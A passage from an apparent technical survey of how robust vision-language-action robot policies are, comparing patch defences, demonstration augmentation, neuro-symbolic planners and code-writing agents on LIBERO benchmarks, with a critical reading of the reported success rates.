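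The LIBERO suites contain different tasks but use the same simulated arm. If patches work largely by imitating the arm, as the tests with a second arm suggest, an encoder that has learned to resist a false arm in one task should resist it in others. Nobody has tested whether the updates would also help a policy for a different robot.

On long tasks, success with the task's own defence falls by almost half, from 85.2% to 43.8%, when the attacker adapts. Worst-case success could be even lower, because the adaptive attacker still uses EDPA. Zhang and colleagues also tried a different attack, Attention-Guided Semantic Disruption (AGSD), on the original OpenVLA. With updates from EDPA training, success under AGSD was 2.0% on LIBERO-Goal and 0.8% on LIBERO-Long, hardly better than with no defence.

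Updates from another defence, SARF, resisted both attacks, with success rates of about 72% on LIBERO-Goal and 44% on LIBERO-Long. But SARF and AGSD come from the same earlier paper, so these results don't show how well SARF would resist an attack its designers didn't know about.

The method also helped on a real PiPER arm running π0, again with updates from two other tasks. Across four tasks, with 100 trials per task in each condition, average success was 68.0% without a patch and 20.3% with a printed EDPA patch. The transferred update raised success under the patch to 45.8%, which recovered about half of the lost success and was close to the 48.5% of a defence trained on each task. Zhang and colleagues don't report the defended robots' success without a patch, and they didn't test a harmless print or a printed patch optimised against the defence.

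### Rearranging the demonstrations

Training against patches does nothing for an object that stands in a new place. *RageVLA*, a policy by Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, addresses that by rearranging LIBERO's demonstrations. Singh and Kanjilal cut each demonstration into phases such as approaching, grasping and placing, and link every phase to the object it concerns. They then move and rotate the objects and fixtures and carry the hand's path along with them. If *T*ₒ is an object's old pose, *T̃*ₒ its new pose and *T*ₑ the pose of the hand, the new pose of the hand is

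$$\tilde T_e = \tilde T_o\, T_o^{-1}\, T_e.$$

One rule for generating new trajectories from existing demonstrations keeps the hand's movement relative to the object the same. A simulator runs each new trajectory and keeps it only if the task succeeds. Other rules move tasks into different rooms and onto different tables, and a language model writes 20 paraphrases of every instruction. These steps expanded LIBERO's demonstrations into 132,610 training trajectories.

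The policy is small, with 0.21 billion parameters in total. Unlike a normal VLA, it uses a separate detector to turn the main camera image into a list of objects with their positions and angles. Its action network receives this list along with image features and the instruction. To test whether the policy uses the list, Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the positions in it while leaving the camera images correct. Success on LIBERO-Object fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy evidently relies on the list, which a person could read and check.

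When the researchers moved the target object 28 cm along one axis of the table, the policy still succeeded in 86.5% of rollouts, compared with 10.5% for π0.5 in the same test. Along the other axis, the rates were 49.5% and 7.0%. In LIBERO-PRO, OpenVLA and π0 always failed when the displacement exceeded 0.2 simulator units, which the researchers say corresponds to 14 cm.

*From Pixels to Actions* (Fan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) presents NEO-VLA, which has no separate image encoder and feeds small squares of the picture almost directly into the language model. Its action network can read from many of the model's layers, including early ones that still hold fine visual detail. NEO-VLA was trained on 2.2 million robot episodes and scored 89.7% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 84.4% for π0.5 in the same comparison. With a moved camera it succeeded in 94.5% of rollouts, against 78.4% for π0.5, but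 from a new starting pose it did no better (72.6% against 73.6%).

Fan and colleagues caution that such scores come from models with different training data and camera set-ups. NEO-VLA also receives each camera's rotation and lens data, which may help when the camera moves. In their controlled comparison, NEO-VLA beat two backbones with ordinary encoders after the same robot training, but the comparison used only standard LIBERO.

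LIBERO-PRO separates the two approaches clearly:

| Change | π0.5 | RageVLA | NEO-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects look different | 96% | 72% | 84% |
| Objects swap places | 21% | 59% | 3% |
| Reworded instruction | 96% | 93% | 98% |
| New task | 26% | 52% | 6% |
| New table | 53% | 86% | – |

The 26% for π0.5 comes from a re-evaluation, cited by Singh and Kanjilal, in which the policy received the right instructions. The published leaderboard lists 1%, and NEO-VLA's 6% may have the same flaw. The corrected figure raises π0.5's average over the five changes from 53% to about 58%, so RageVLA, at 72%, leads by less than the leaderboard suggests. RageVLA's advantage on new tasks comes entirely from LIBERO-Object and the long tasks, and it scores slightly below π0.5 on the other two suites.

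NEO-VLA scores 82.4% for layout changes on LIBERO-Plus but 3% with swapped objects. The gap is less surprising given that many of those layout changes only add objects and leave the target in place.

### How far the protection reaches, and what it costs

Guo and colleagues' results support their argument that training against one kind of disturbance also helps with others, but only from inputs to actions. Training on disturbed inputs alone raised π0's average success under action disturbances from 44.5% to 48.5%, a little under half of the full method's gain. Training on disturbed actions alone improved performance with dead pixels but worsened it with shifted and rotated images, and left average success over the six image disturbances at about 62%. RageVLA's training varied positions but not colours or textures. When objects look different in the long tasks, it succeeds in 45% of rollouts,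 about half π0.5's rate.

| Method | Success without disturbance | Data | Training | Change it handles poorly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustVLA on π0 | 96.0% before, 95.5% after | Disturbed copies of existing recordings | 30,000 steps, each with six extra gradient calculations | External force |
| EDPA's defence on OpenVLA | 74.7% before, 73.3% after | Existing images with patches | 50,000 steps per policy, encoder only | AGSD patches |
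| Transferred updates on OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2% before and after on Goal, 93.2% and 92.4% on Long | None for the new task | None for the new task, 50,000 steps for each source | AGSD patches (tested on OpenVLA) |
| RageVLA | 96% | 132,610 generated trajectories | Small action network from scratch | New appearance |
| NEO-VLA | 97.4% | 2.2 million robot episodes, plus in-house data | 263,400 steps with 8,192 examples each | Swapped positions |

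These methods usually lower ordinary performance by one or two percentage points, though the transferred update lowered π0's success on LIBERO-Long from 81.0% to 75.8%. Unlike BYOVLA, they don't need to call an outside model while the robot works. A rollout with BYOVLA took about 50 times as long as one with RobustVLA.

Fine-tuning for robot control can make a policy fragile. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned one version of NEO-VLA on robot actions alone and another on actions mixed with ordinary image-and-text tasks. In randomised scenes from RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, the actions-only version succeeded in 10.7% of rollouts and the mixed version in 69.4%. They don't report the actions-only version's score in unchanged scenes, so it may be a worse policy everywhere.

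RageVLA's data needed no new human demonstrations, but only because a simulator could check every trajectory and supply the exact position of every object. Its detector would need another source of labels on a real robot, and it recognises only the kinds of objects that appear in LIBERO.

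## A symbolic plan placed above a learned policy

RageVLA's detector turns the camera image into a readable list of objects. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a readable layer on the language side. It converts the instruction into a sequence of named steps, tracks which step the robot has reached, and passes that step to an ordinary VLA, VLA-Adapter, to carry out. VLA-Adapter lost more than half of its successes on LIBERO-Para's reworded instructions. Zhu and colleagues report that the added layer raises its success rate from 45.4% to 51.8% on LIBERO-Plus, and from 40% to 60% on a real arm.

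### One instruction, step by step

One of the LIBERO-Long instructions is "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it". A fixed grammar with no learned parts splits the sentence at "and" and replaces "it" with the drawer. It also turns "put" into two steps, because the robot has to pick the bowl up first. The plan then has three primitives:

1. pick up the black bowl
2. place the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet
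3. close the bottom drawer of the cabinet

The grammar has seven operations (pick, place, open, close, turn on, turn off and push), and object names are free text. The planning step runs once, before the robot moves, and doesn't use the camera image. The plan therefore can't change during the task, whereas a written program can contain loops and checks.

VLA-Adapter receives the full instruction followed by "now:" and the current step, such as "pick up the black bowl". Each primitive has the same wording in every task, but the input also includes the user's own sentence.

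A pointer marks the current step. VLA-Adapter produces actions in chunks of eight, and before each chunk the pointer can move forward by one step. If *m* is its position, *M* the number of steps and *d* the number of chunks since it last moved, the rule is

$$m \to m + 1 \quad \text{if} \quad g > \tfrac12,\;\; \Gamma = 1,\;\; d \ge 2 \;\text{ and }\; m < M.$$

The pointer advances only when all four conditions hold. A small neural classifier outputs the number *g*, which estimates whether the step is complete, and *Γ* is a symbolic check on the gripper. For "pick", *Γ* is 1 only if the last command closed the gripper and the fingers are still apart, which means something is between them. For "place", the robot must have held something during the step and then opened the gripper. "Open", "close" and "push" have no gripper check, so once the minimum time has passed, advancing depends only on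 the classifier.

Because the gripper check uses only finger positions and commands, a patch in the camera image can't make it register a grasp that didn't happen. The check doesn't identify the object, though, so a grasp of the wrong bowl would pass. The pointer also never moves back, so if the robot drops the bowl after the pointer has reached "place", the robot continues with that step.

Zhu and colleagues trained the system on five demonstrations per task instead of LIBERO's usual 50. Software cuts each LIBERO-Long demonstration into steps wherever the gripper closes or opens, so nobody has to label the steps. During training, half of the examples include the current step and half include only the original instruction. The robot then makes 640 practice attempts in simulation and trains further on the successful ones, mixed with the demonstrations.

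### What a symbol can absorb, and its price

The argument for a discrete layer is simple. Suppose a policy *π* depends only on a symbol *q*(*x*), which the system computes from the input *x*. If a disturbance *δ* leaves the symbol unchanged, it leaves the actions unchanged too:

$$q(x+\delta) = q(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(q(x+\delta)) = \pi(q(x)).$$

An end-to-end policy has no such guarantee. Any small change in its input can shift the action slightly, and the shifts can build up over a rollout.

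*GraSP-VLA* (Neau, Falomir and colleagues, 2025) uses this property to handle brief perception errors. The system describes a scene through relations such as "glass on table" and uses them to choose which of several small VLA policies to run. Because a detector may report for a single frame that one object is below another when it is above it, the system accepts a change only after the detector has reported the same relation in three consecutive frames. If the detector were wrong in 5% of frames, independently, the probability of three errors in a row would be 0.05³, or one in 8,000. But a patch or an unusual camera angle can cause the same error in every frame, and the system would then accept the false relation.

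The guarantee also requires that the policy receive only the symbol. In NS-VLA, the policy also receives the camera image and the user's sentence, so its actions depend on both *x* and *q*(*x*). A disturbance can therefore affect the actions even when the plan is right. A robot that relies on its cameras to find and grasp a bowl can't avoid this completely.

The price of a discrete layer is that a disturbance that does change the symbol can change the whole task. An attacker can aim for exactly this, as in the attacks on written reasoning. If *p* is the probability that the plan is right, and *s*_right and *s*_wrong are the success rates with a right and a wrong plan, then

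$$\text{success} = p\, s_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\, s_{\text{wrong}}.$$

The plan gives an advantage over an end-to-end policy with success rate *s*_end if

$$p > \frac{s_{\text{end}} - s_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{right}} - s_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

Suppose the robot succeeds 90% of the time with the right plan and 5% with a wrong one, while an end-to-end policy succeeds 60% of the time. To match the end-to-end policy, the plan has to be right about 65% of the time (0.55/0.85). If the plan has five parts that must all be right, and their errors are independent, each part has to be right about 92% of the time.

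With numbers from the paraphrase experiments on OpenVLA, this formula gives a break-even of (37.6 − 2.4)/(85.6 − 2.4), or about 42%, for replacing a restructured sentence with one of the training instructions. Even crude letter matching chose the right instruction more often than that.

A distribution shift can change every term in the formula. Suppose a moved camera lowers the end-to-end policy's success from 60% to 30%. If *s*_right stays at 90%, the plan has to be right only 29% of the time to match it. But the policy that carries out the plan uses the same camera, so *s*_right will probably fall too. If it falls to 50%, the plan has to be right 56% of the time, and if it falls to 30%, even a perfect plan gives no advantage.

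### NS-VLA under changed conditions

Zhu and colleagues tested both systems on 1,200 of the changed tasks in LIBERO-Plus, 300 from each suite:

| Kind of change | Tasks | VLA-Adapter | NS-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 191 | 50.8% | 53.4% |
| Starting pose | 186 | 19.4% | 23.1% |
| Wording | 185 | 48.6% | 56.2% |
| Light | 136 | 58.8% | 71.3% |
| Background | 129 | 55.8% | 59.7% |
| Sensor noise | 191 | 42.9% | 55.0% |
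| Layout | 182 | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| All | 1,200 | 45.4% | 51.8% |

LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Goal serve as built-in controls. On these suites, the plan has only one step, the original instruction, so NS-VLA behaves exactly like VLA-Adapter with the same weights. Some of these tasks involve several actions, such as picking up the soup and placing it in the basket, but the researchers deliberately left the parser off. Any benefit from the plan should therefore appear only on LIBERO-Long.

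NS-VLA's whole gain over VLA-Adapter comes from LIBERO-Long, where NS-VLA succeeded on 80 of 300 tasks and VLA-Adapter on none. On the 900 tasks from the other three suites, NS-VLA succeeded on 542 and VLA-Adapter on 545.

However, the VLA-Adapter used in this LIBERO-Plus test had a 0% success rate even on unchanged LIBERO-Long tasks. Zhu and colleagues had trained it three times with different random seeds, and the other two versions scored 42.5% and 45.5%. The table's large gains under changed light and sensor noise are therefore poor evidence of robustness. The main NS-VLA model's 42.0% on unchanged tasks is also no better than the scores of the two versions that trained properly.

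A second seed gives a fairer comparison. Across all 2,519 LIBERO-Long tasks in LIBERO-Plus, NS-VLA succeeded 47.1% of the time and VLA-Adapter 31.2%. Some of this gap probably existed before any disturbance. The averages and standard deviations reported for 500 unchanged rollouts imply success rates of about 56% and 39% for NS-VLA's other two seeds, and 43% and 46% for VLA-Adapter's. The NS-VLA seed in this comparison had more successes in practice than the third seed, so it is probably the one with 56%. If so, NS-VLA kept about 84% of its normal success and VLA-Adapter about 70%. This is some evidence that NS-VLA is more robust, but it comes from a single training run of each system.

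The results by difficulty of rewording have the same problem, because they appear to include the failed version of VLA-Adapter and because the parser wasn't running outside LIBERO-Long. NS-VLA succeeded in 66% to 69% of rollouts at the first four of five difficulty levels, while VLA-Adapter fell from 64% to 46%. At the fifth level, both succeeded only about 30% of the time.

For one reworded instruction, "could you place the black bowl ... and make sure its closed", the grammar produced a pick step and a place step but no close step. The robot still succeeded, probably because VLA-Adapter also received the user's sentence. A system that carried out only the plan would have left the drawer open.

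On the real arm, NS-VLA succeeded in 60 of 100 trials and VLA-Adapter in 40. The gain was 20 percentage points on each type of task, including simple picking, where NS-VLA succeeded in 22 of 30 trials and VLA-Adapter in 16. A picking task has only one step, so the plan can't help while the robot is working. Differences in training may account for the gain, and with 30 trials some of it could be chance.

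### A plan in training and a plan in use

The ablations help separate the effect of the plan during the task from its effect on training. Zhu and colleagues ran 500 unchanged LIBERO-Long rollouts with each version, all from the seed on which VLA-Adapter had failed:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full system | 40.6% |
| No gripper check | 39.0% |
| No plan or pointer during the task | 38.0% |
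| No practice attempts | 28.2% |
| VLA-Adapter, no steps in training | 0.0% |

The version without a plan or pointer has the same weights as the full system but receives only the original instruction. It scores 2.6 points lower, with a 95% interval from 8.0 points lower to 1.2 points higher, so the real effect could be zero. The practice attempts make a much larger difference.

The 40-point gap in the last row exaggerates the effect of training on separate steps. On the two seeds where VLA-Adapter trained properly, NS-VLA without practice attempts averaged about 48% and VLA-Adapter about 44%. The labelled steps may also have kept training from failing on the first seed, but one failure in three runs is too little evidence to tell.

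The gripper check made the pointer much more accurate. When the pointer moved on, the robot had completed the step, or did so within three chunks, in 68% of cases with the check and 23% without it. Success rose by only 1.6 points. In the break-even formula, raising *p* by a given amount raises success by that amount times *s*_right − *s*_wrong. Such a small gain from a much more accurate pointer suggests that this difference is small, and that the policy in NS-VLA does nearly as well under the wrong step as under the right one, so a correct plan adds little.

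### Structured reasoning without a strict bottleneck

*Guide, Think, Act* (Ling, Lian and colleagues, 2026) puts more information into the intermediate layer. Its model, GTA-VLA, first lists the steps of the task, then outputs a box around the target object and a point where the robot should touch it, and then a rough path for the hand across the image. It was trained to do this on about 306,000 robot recordings with automatically generated labels. A user can also supply a point, a box or a path, which the model takes into account when producing its own.

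The network that produces the motions receives the internal features that the model computed while writing this text, rather than the text itself, along with new camera images and the robot's joint positions. The internal features are continuous, so a small disturbance can change them even if every written word stays the same. Any gain in robustness must come from the structure of the reasoning or the training on it, or from other differences between the models.

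Ling and colleagues compared GTA-VLA with X-VLA on SIMPLER tasks and on a set of changed versions that they built themselves:

| Change | X-VLA | GTA-VLA | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 81.2% | 5.2 |
| Camera position | 27.1% | 39.6% | 12.5 |
| Light | 68.8% | 76.1% | 7.3 |
| Robot's starting state and motion noise | 68.7% | 79.2% | 10.5 |
| Wording | 66.3% | 68.1% | 1.8 |
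| Unfamiliar object | 36.2% | 58.3% | 22.1 |
| Distracting objects | 46.9% | 50.0% | 3.1 |

GTA-VLA has its largest advantage with unfamiliar objects, where explicitly locating the target could help. Rewording the instructions lowers its success rate by 13 points, compared with 10 for X-VLA, so writing out the steps didn't protect it from changes in language. Moving the camera still halves its success rate.

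The two models have different backbones and training data, so the table can't show how much the written reasoning contributes. Ling and colleagues tested that separately, but only without disturbances. Average success fell from 81.2% to 66.7% when they left out the object locations, to 68.8% when they left out the task steps, and to 78.1% when they left out the path.

They also trained a version that wrote free-form reasoning based on the same labels, and it reached 65.6%. Only the format changed, so this is better evidence for structure than a comparison with a model that had no such labels. Free-form reasoning lowered success on two of the four tasks, from 75.0% to 20.8% on the eggplant task and from 66.7% to 50.0% on the cube task, but slightly improved it on the other two. Nobody has repeated the comparison under changed conditions.

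To estimate how much a correct intermediate would help, the researchers in another experiment took the target's true location from the simulator and gave it to GTA-VLA as a point or a box. With unfamiliar objects, success was 27.8% with a detailed written instruction, 40.9% with a point and 56.9% with a box. With several similar objects on the table, success was 37.5% with the instruction, 54.2% with a point and 43.7% with a box. The box may have done worse than the point here because it can also contain part of a neighbouring object.

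A true box doubled success with unfamiliar objects, but 43% of rollouts still failed. In the formula's terms, *s*_right was closer to 57% than to the 90% in the example. Better symbols can't fix any remaining failures in which the robot locates the object correctly but grasps it badly. The experiment didn't test a wrong point or box, which would have given an estimate of *s*_wrong.

### True and predicted intermediates

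In normal use, the system has to predict these locations itself. *RoboInter1.5* (2026) provides a dataset for this. It contains over 230,000 robot recordings with more than ten kinds of labels, including object locations, grasp points and subtasks. Software produced many of the labels, and people checked them.

One version of the robot policy built on this dataset has a separate planner and executor. The planner predicts the intermediate information, and the executor uses that information, the instruction and camera images to produce motions. The executor receives the true labels during training but the planner's predictions in use, so the planner's errors are a distribution shift for the executor.

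The planner's accuracy varies widely with the kind of information. This table compares a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, with the same model after training on questions made from the new labels:

| Prediction | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the object | 51.2% | 75.1% |
| Where to grasp | 14.7% | 37.8% |
| Where to place the object | 38.2% | 56.9% |
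| Location of the gripper | 10.2% | 62.0% |
| Whether the robot is touching the object | 52.5% | 75.6% |

The contact question has two possible answers, so guessing gives 50%. The location test is lenient, since a predicted box counts as right if its overlap with the true box is more than a tenth of the area the two cover together. Even so, only the object's location and the contact question exceed the 65% from the earlier example. If a task required the right object, grasp and placement, and the errors were independent, all three would be right only 16% of the time.

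The robot could do better than the formula suggests, because the formula only distinguishes right from wrong, which suits the name of a step better than a position in the image. A grasp box that misses by two centimetres is a smaller mistake than choosing the wrong object, and the executor can also use the camera image to correct it.

One remedy is to train the later stage on imperfect intermediate information. *RoboInter1.5* randomly disturbs this information while training a model that predicts video of the robot's future actions, so that the model can cope with the planner's errors. Ling and colleagues similarly added noise to the points, boxes and paths used to train GTA-VLA.

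A policy can also become so dependent on an intermediate that it fails without it. In *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained π0.5 to sort surgical instruments on a real robot. A ring drawn in the camera image marked where the instrument should go, and the instruction referred only to the "highlighted" container. The robot chose the right container in all ten trials with the ring but only five times without it, which is what guessing between two containers would give.

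Chavan and colleagues also trained a version on unmarked images, pushing the model's attention towards the locations marked in the other version. It succeeded in all ten trials without a ring. This shows that a robot can do the task without a marker in the image, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attention training because this version's instructions named the left or right container. Chavan and colleagues plan to place a task graph above the policy, with preconditions for each step and a memory of completed steps, but they haven't yet tested the full system.

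### Where the rules are known

A symbolic plan is most useful when a planner can reliably work out the right steps but a learned policy can't. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan et al., 2026) tested this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of blocks without placing a larger block on a smaller one. Its neuro-symbolic system uses a classical planner to choose the moves and learned skills to carry them out. In simulation with three blocks, the system succeeded 95% of the time, while the better of two fine-tuned versions of π0 succeeded 34% of the time. With four blocks, which neither system had trained on, the rates were 78% and 0%.

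The puzzle is close to ideal for a symbolic planner. It has few objects and complete rules, so once the planner knows where the blocks are, it can find the shortest solution every time. The shortest solution takes seven moves with three blocks and 15 with four. The learned skills only have to move one block at a time, however many blocks the puzzle has. An end-to-end policy has to infer the order of moves from demonstrations, and the order for three blocks doesn't solve the puzzle with four.

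The shift in this experiment is a longer task, while the camera, lighting and wording stay the same. The experiment is good evidence that a planner extends skills to new sequences, but it doesn't show that a planner helps a robot handle noisy images. In a household, someone would also have to write down the rules, which the puzzle already defines.

### Structure without symbols, and symbols without meaning

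Earlier work shows that an intermediate representation can improve robustness without being discrete. *Robust Policies via Mid-Level Visual Representations* (2020) used reinforcement learning to train robot manipulation and navigation policies. Instead of raw pixels, the policies received features from networks trained on vision tasks such as estimating depth or finding edges. These policies learned faster and performed better in new environments than policies trained from scratch. The features also worked better under larger shifts than domain randomisation, which varies the appearance of the training scenes.

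These features are continuous, so discreteness can't explain the improvement. A network that estimates depth has learned to ignore much of a surface's colour and pattern, which helps when a table looks different but has the same shape. It learned this from additional labelled images, so the improvement comes from added supervision as well as structure.

The discrete key-value bottleneck, which Träuble and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests almost the opposite case, in which the codes are discrete but nobody has given them a meaning. A frozen image encoder turns a picture into a vector *e*. The system finds the nearest of many stored vectors, called keys, and passes on only the value that belongs to that key. If *d*₁ is the distance to the nearest key and *d*₂ the distance to the second nearest, the choice of key stays the same for any change in *e* with

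$$\lVert \Delta e \rVert < \frac{d_2 - d_1}{2}.$$

This adds a definite limit to the earlier argument for discreteness. But the limit applies to the encoder's features, and a small change in the pixels can change the features a lot. EDPA patches exploit this in robot policies, and a codebook placed after a fragile encoder wouldn't stop them.

Träuble and colleagues designed the bottleneck mainly for training data whose distribution changes over time. New examples update only the values they use, and in image classification tests this reduced how much the network forgot of its earlier learning. A printed patch or a moved camera poses a different problem for a robot, because the change comes after training, when the stored values no longer adapt.

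## Robots controlled by written programs, tested under the same changes

A program-writing agent is a language model that controls a robot by writing code or issuing structured calls to primitives. Unlike NS-VLA, it can change its plan while the robot works by measuring the scene, checking what a movement achieved and rewriting the part that failed. On LIBERO-PRO's swapped positions and new tasks, several of these agents succeed in 70% to 99% of rollouts, while the published average for π0.5 is about 11%.

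Besides a symbolic layer, the agents have larger language models, depth images, more time and often some practice on the tasks. Any of these could raise a score, so the gap is weaker evidence for the symbolic layer than it looks.

### One task, handled in code

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *CaPtain*, trained a small vision-language model to control a robot arm in Python. The model can call 22 functions for perception, measurement and motion, but no ready-made "grasp" or "place". To put a bowl on a plate, it first requests camera images with depth, meaning the distance to whatever each pixel shows. A separate segmentation model then marks the pixels that belong to the bowl, and software turns them into points in space. For a camera with focal length *f* (in pixels) and image centre (*c*ₓ, *c*ᵧ), standard geometry places a pixel (*u*, *v*) at depth *d* at

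$$X = \frac{d\,(u - c_x)}{f}, \qquad Y = \frac{d\,(v - c_y)}{f}, \qquad Z = d.$$

With a focal length of 300 pixels and a bowl 0.9 m away, a ten-pixel error shifts the estimated position by 3 cm, which can be enough to miss the rim. So a program also depends on the image, but its perception error is a number that someone can check.

The program uses these points to work out the bowl's centre and size, chooses a pose for the hand and calls the motion function. The arm moves in a straight line and normally stops at first contact. Every motion returns a short text report with the distance moved, the peak force and the gripper's opening before and after. If the fingers have closed completely, they hold nothing, and the program can back the arm away, look again and try another point. An average rollout on LIBERO takes 33 requests to the model and 17 physical actions.

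*ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that also repairs its program between runs. In one simulated task, the robot had to drive to a table and pick up a radio. It found the radio but never got close. The log of every function call recorded successful perception but repeated planning errors from the navigation function. The target position was within about 20 cm of the table's edge, inside the zone that the planner keeps clear to avoid collisions. The agent left the perception and grasping code alone and wrote a routine that tries approaches from several angles. The robot then reached the radio from another side.

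ASPIRE saves such a repair as a short note describing the symptom, when the fix applies and what to do. A second agent has to reproduce the fix before the note enters a library that agents working on other tasks can read. To avoid repeatedly patching one bad idea, ASPIRE also runs an evolutionary search. The language model writes several candidate programs based on the three best so far and their failures, tries them all on practice layouts, and repeats this until one scores well enough or the budget runs out. ASPIRE then evaluates the best program once on layouts that the agent did not practise on.

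### Whole programs and single calls

CaP-Agent0, from *CaP-X* (2026), writes a new program for every starting layout and retries when it fails. ASPIRE writes one program per LIBERO-PRO task and uses it for all the test layouts. Both use separate perception models and motion software instead of a VLA.

*Harness VLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a VLA instead. Its planner chooses one structured call at a time from a fixed menu. Six of the calls make simple movements, such as moving the hand to a point or opening the gripper. The seventh briefly gives control to a frozen π0.5, for example to grasp a carton. If the grasp misses, the planner can move the hand to a better starting point and call the VLA again.

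Before the test, the planner practises each task on one starting layout, where it can reset the scene any number of times. It saves the successful sequence of calls, replacing fixed coordinates with queries such as "where is the bowl?". During the test it can't reset the scene and has fewer steps.

In their survey, Li and colleagues do not count such calls as a program, because each one runs as soon as the model issues it and nothing specifies the behaviour in advance. The calls are still a symbolic layer, since they name a skill and often a target. But as with NS-VLA, a disturbance can reach the VLA through the camera images.

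### Scores on LIBERO-PRO

Papers on these agents usually report results only for LIBERO-PRO's swapped positions and new tasks. Many leave out the suite of long tasks, so the table gives one average over the other three suites (Spatial, Object and Goal) and another over all four.

| System | Language model | What moves the arm | Practice on the tested tasks | Trials per task and change | Three suites | Four suites |
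|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness VLA's frozen VLA, alone | None | VLA | – | 10 | 56.2% | 50.0% |
| CaP-Agent0 | Three models together | Primitives | None | 50 | 18.2% | – |
| ASPIRE | Claude Opus 4.6 | Primitives | Separate layouts | Held-out layouts | 71.7% | – |
| ASPIRE | Claude Opus 5.5 | Primitives | Separate layouts | Held-out layouts | – | 99% |
| Harness VLA | GPT-5.5 | Primitives and VLA | One layout, saved in memory | 10 | 79.3% | 72.1% |
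| Harness VLA | Claude Opus 4.7 | Primitives and VLA | One layout, saved in memory | 10 | 87.7% | 82.4% |
| RoboFoundry | – | Primitives | During the scored trials | 50 | 91.9% | – |
| CaPtain | Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters, trained | Primitives | Original LIBERO tasks only | 10 | 78.5% | 68.6% |

Liang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFoundry*, compare their 91.9% with 87.8% for Harness VLA. RoboFoundry revises its own memory, skills and recovery rules after studying records of its attempts, and it goes on doing so during the scored trials. Its early failures count against it, but by the fiftieth trial of a task it has had 49 chances to learn. Harness VLA had built its memory beforehand and ran only ten trials per task. The lead of four points could therefore come from a better system, more practice or both. (The comparison also seems to list Harness VLA's scores under the wrong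 suites, which doesn't change the average.)

A second version of RoboFoundry, which received the objects' true positions from the simulator, averaged 98.7%. This removed more than four fifths of the remaining failures, so most of them came from perception rather than the choice of actions.

### One frozen VLA, many planners

The most informative comparison keeps the robot's skills fixed and changes only the planner. *AgenticRoboRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the Harness VLA software and its frozen VLA, with the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B as the planner.

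They first trained the planner on successful rollouts by a larger model with 27 billion parameters. This is ordinary supervised training, in which the planner learns to produce the larger model's reasoning and calls. Reinforcement learning followed. The planner tried each starting layout six times, and the only reward *R* was 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training signal for attempt *i* is its reward minus the average reward of the other attempts at the same layout:

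$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne i} R_k.$$

If two of six attempts succeed, each success gets 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 and each failure gets 0 − 2/5 = −0.4. The planner learns nothing from a layout on which all six attempts succeed or all six fail. The reinforcement stage used 2,304 attempts in total.

All rows below use the same software and frozen VLA. The LIBERO-PRO scores come from 800 rollouts each and the LIBERO-Plus scores from 10,030.

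| Planner | Memory during the test | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, VLA alone | – | 50.0% | – |
| 9B, untrained | No | 18.1% | 19.2% |
| 9B, untrained | Yes | 18.9% | – |
| 9B, supervised training | No | 65.1% | 66.7% |
| 9B, supervised and reinforcement | No | 71.0% | 72.2% |
| 27B | No | 57.9% | – |
| 27B | Yes | 74.0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 72.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 82.4% | – |

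Adding the untrained planner lowers success on LIBERO-PRO by 32 points compared with using no planner, even though it has the same menu of calls as the trained planner and the same VLA to carry them out. Training the planner then raises success by 53 points without any change to the symbolic layer. The layer alone therefore cannot explain the high scores, which is also what the break-even formula predicts.

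Memory also helps only when the planner can use the stored solutions. It raised the 27B planner's score by 16 points and the untrained 9B planner's by less than one.

The 53-point gain on LIBERO-Plus is weaker evidence of robustness than it appears. The untrained planner scores between 17% and 21% under all seven kinds of change, including a moved camera, a reworded instruction and a new tabletop. It may simply be bad at using the calls, because its scores would probably vary more if the changes were its main problem. Its success rate on unchanged tasks would have settled this, but Liu and colleagues didn't report it.

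They also didn't run the frozen VLA alone on LIBERO-Plus. The trained planner beats the published policies by a large margin only when the arm starts in a new pose, with 75% success against 32% for OpenVLA-OFT. It also leads with a moved camera, by 66% to 56%. OpenVLA-OFT does better under the other five kinds of change, for example by 93% to 72% with new backgrounds. π0.5, which is missing from their table, scored 84.4% without a planner in the NEO-VLA study, 12 points more than the trained planner, which was calling a version of π0.5.

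### Better overall, or more robust?

Fan and colleagues do report success on unchanged tasks. They trained CaPtain's 4B model in the same two stages, first on rollouts generated with GPT-6 Astra, a much larger model, and then by reinforcement learning in simulation. These are its success rates, including two sets from LIBERO-MAX, a benchmark that changes scenes either before or during the task:

| Test | Rollouts | Untrained | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
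|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, unchanged | 240 | 0.0% | 55.4% | 73.8% |
| LIBERO-PRO, three suites | 600 | 0.3% | 59.5% | 78.5% |
| LIBERO-PRO, four suites | 800 | 0.2% | 49.2% | 68.6% |
| LIBERO-PRO, sample of four kinds of change | 160 | 0.0% | 48.8% | 68.8% |
| LIBERO-Plus, sample | 700 | 0.0% | 48.6% | 66.1% |
| LIBERO-MAX, changed beforehand | 80 | 0.0% | 51.2% | 70.0% |
| LIBERO-MAX, changed during the task | 80 | 0.0% | 40.0% | 61.2% |

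Before training, the model also wrote code, but it used up its requests misusing the functions. Reinforcement learning then added 18.3 points on unchanged LIBERO, 17.6 on LIBERO-Plus and 19.4 on the four LIBERO-PRO suites. Because these gains are nearly equal, training made the agent generally better at the tasks but did little for its robustness.

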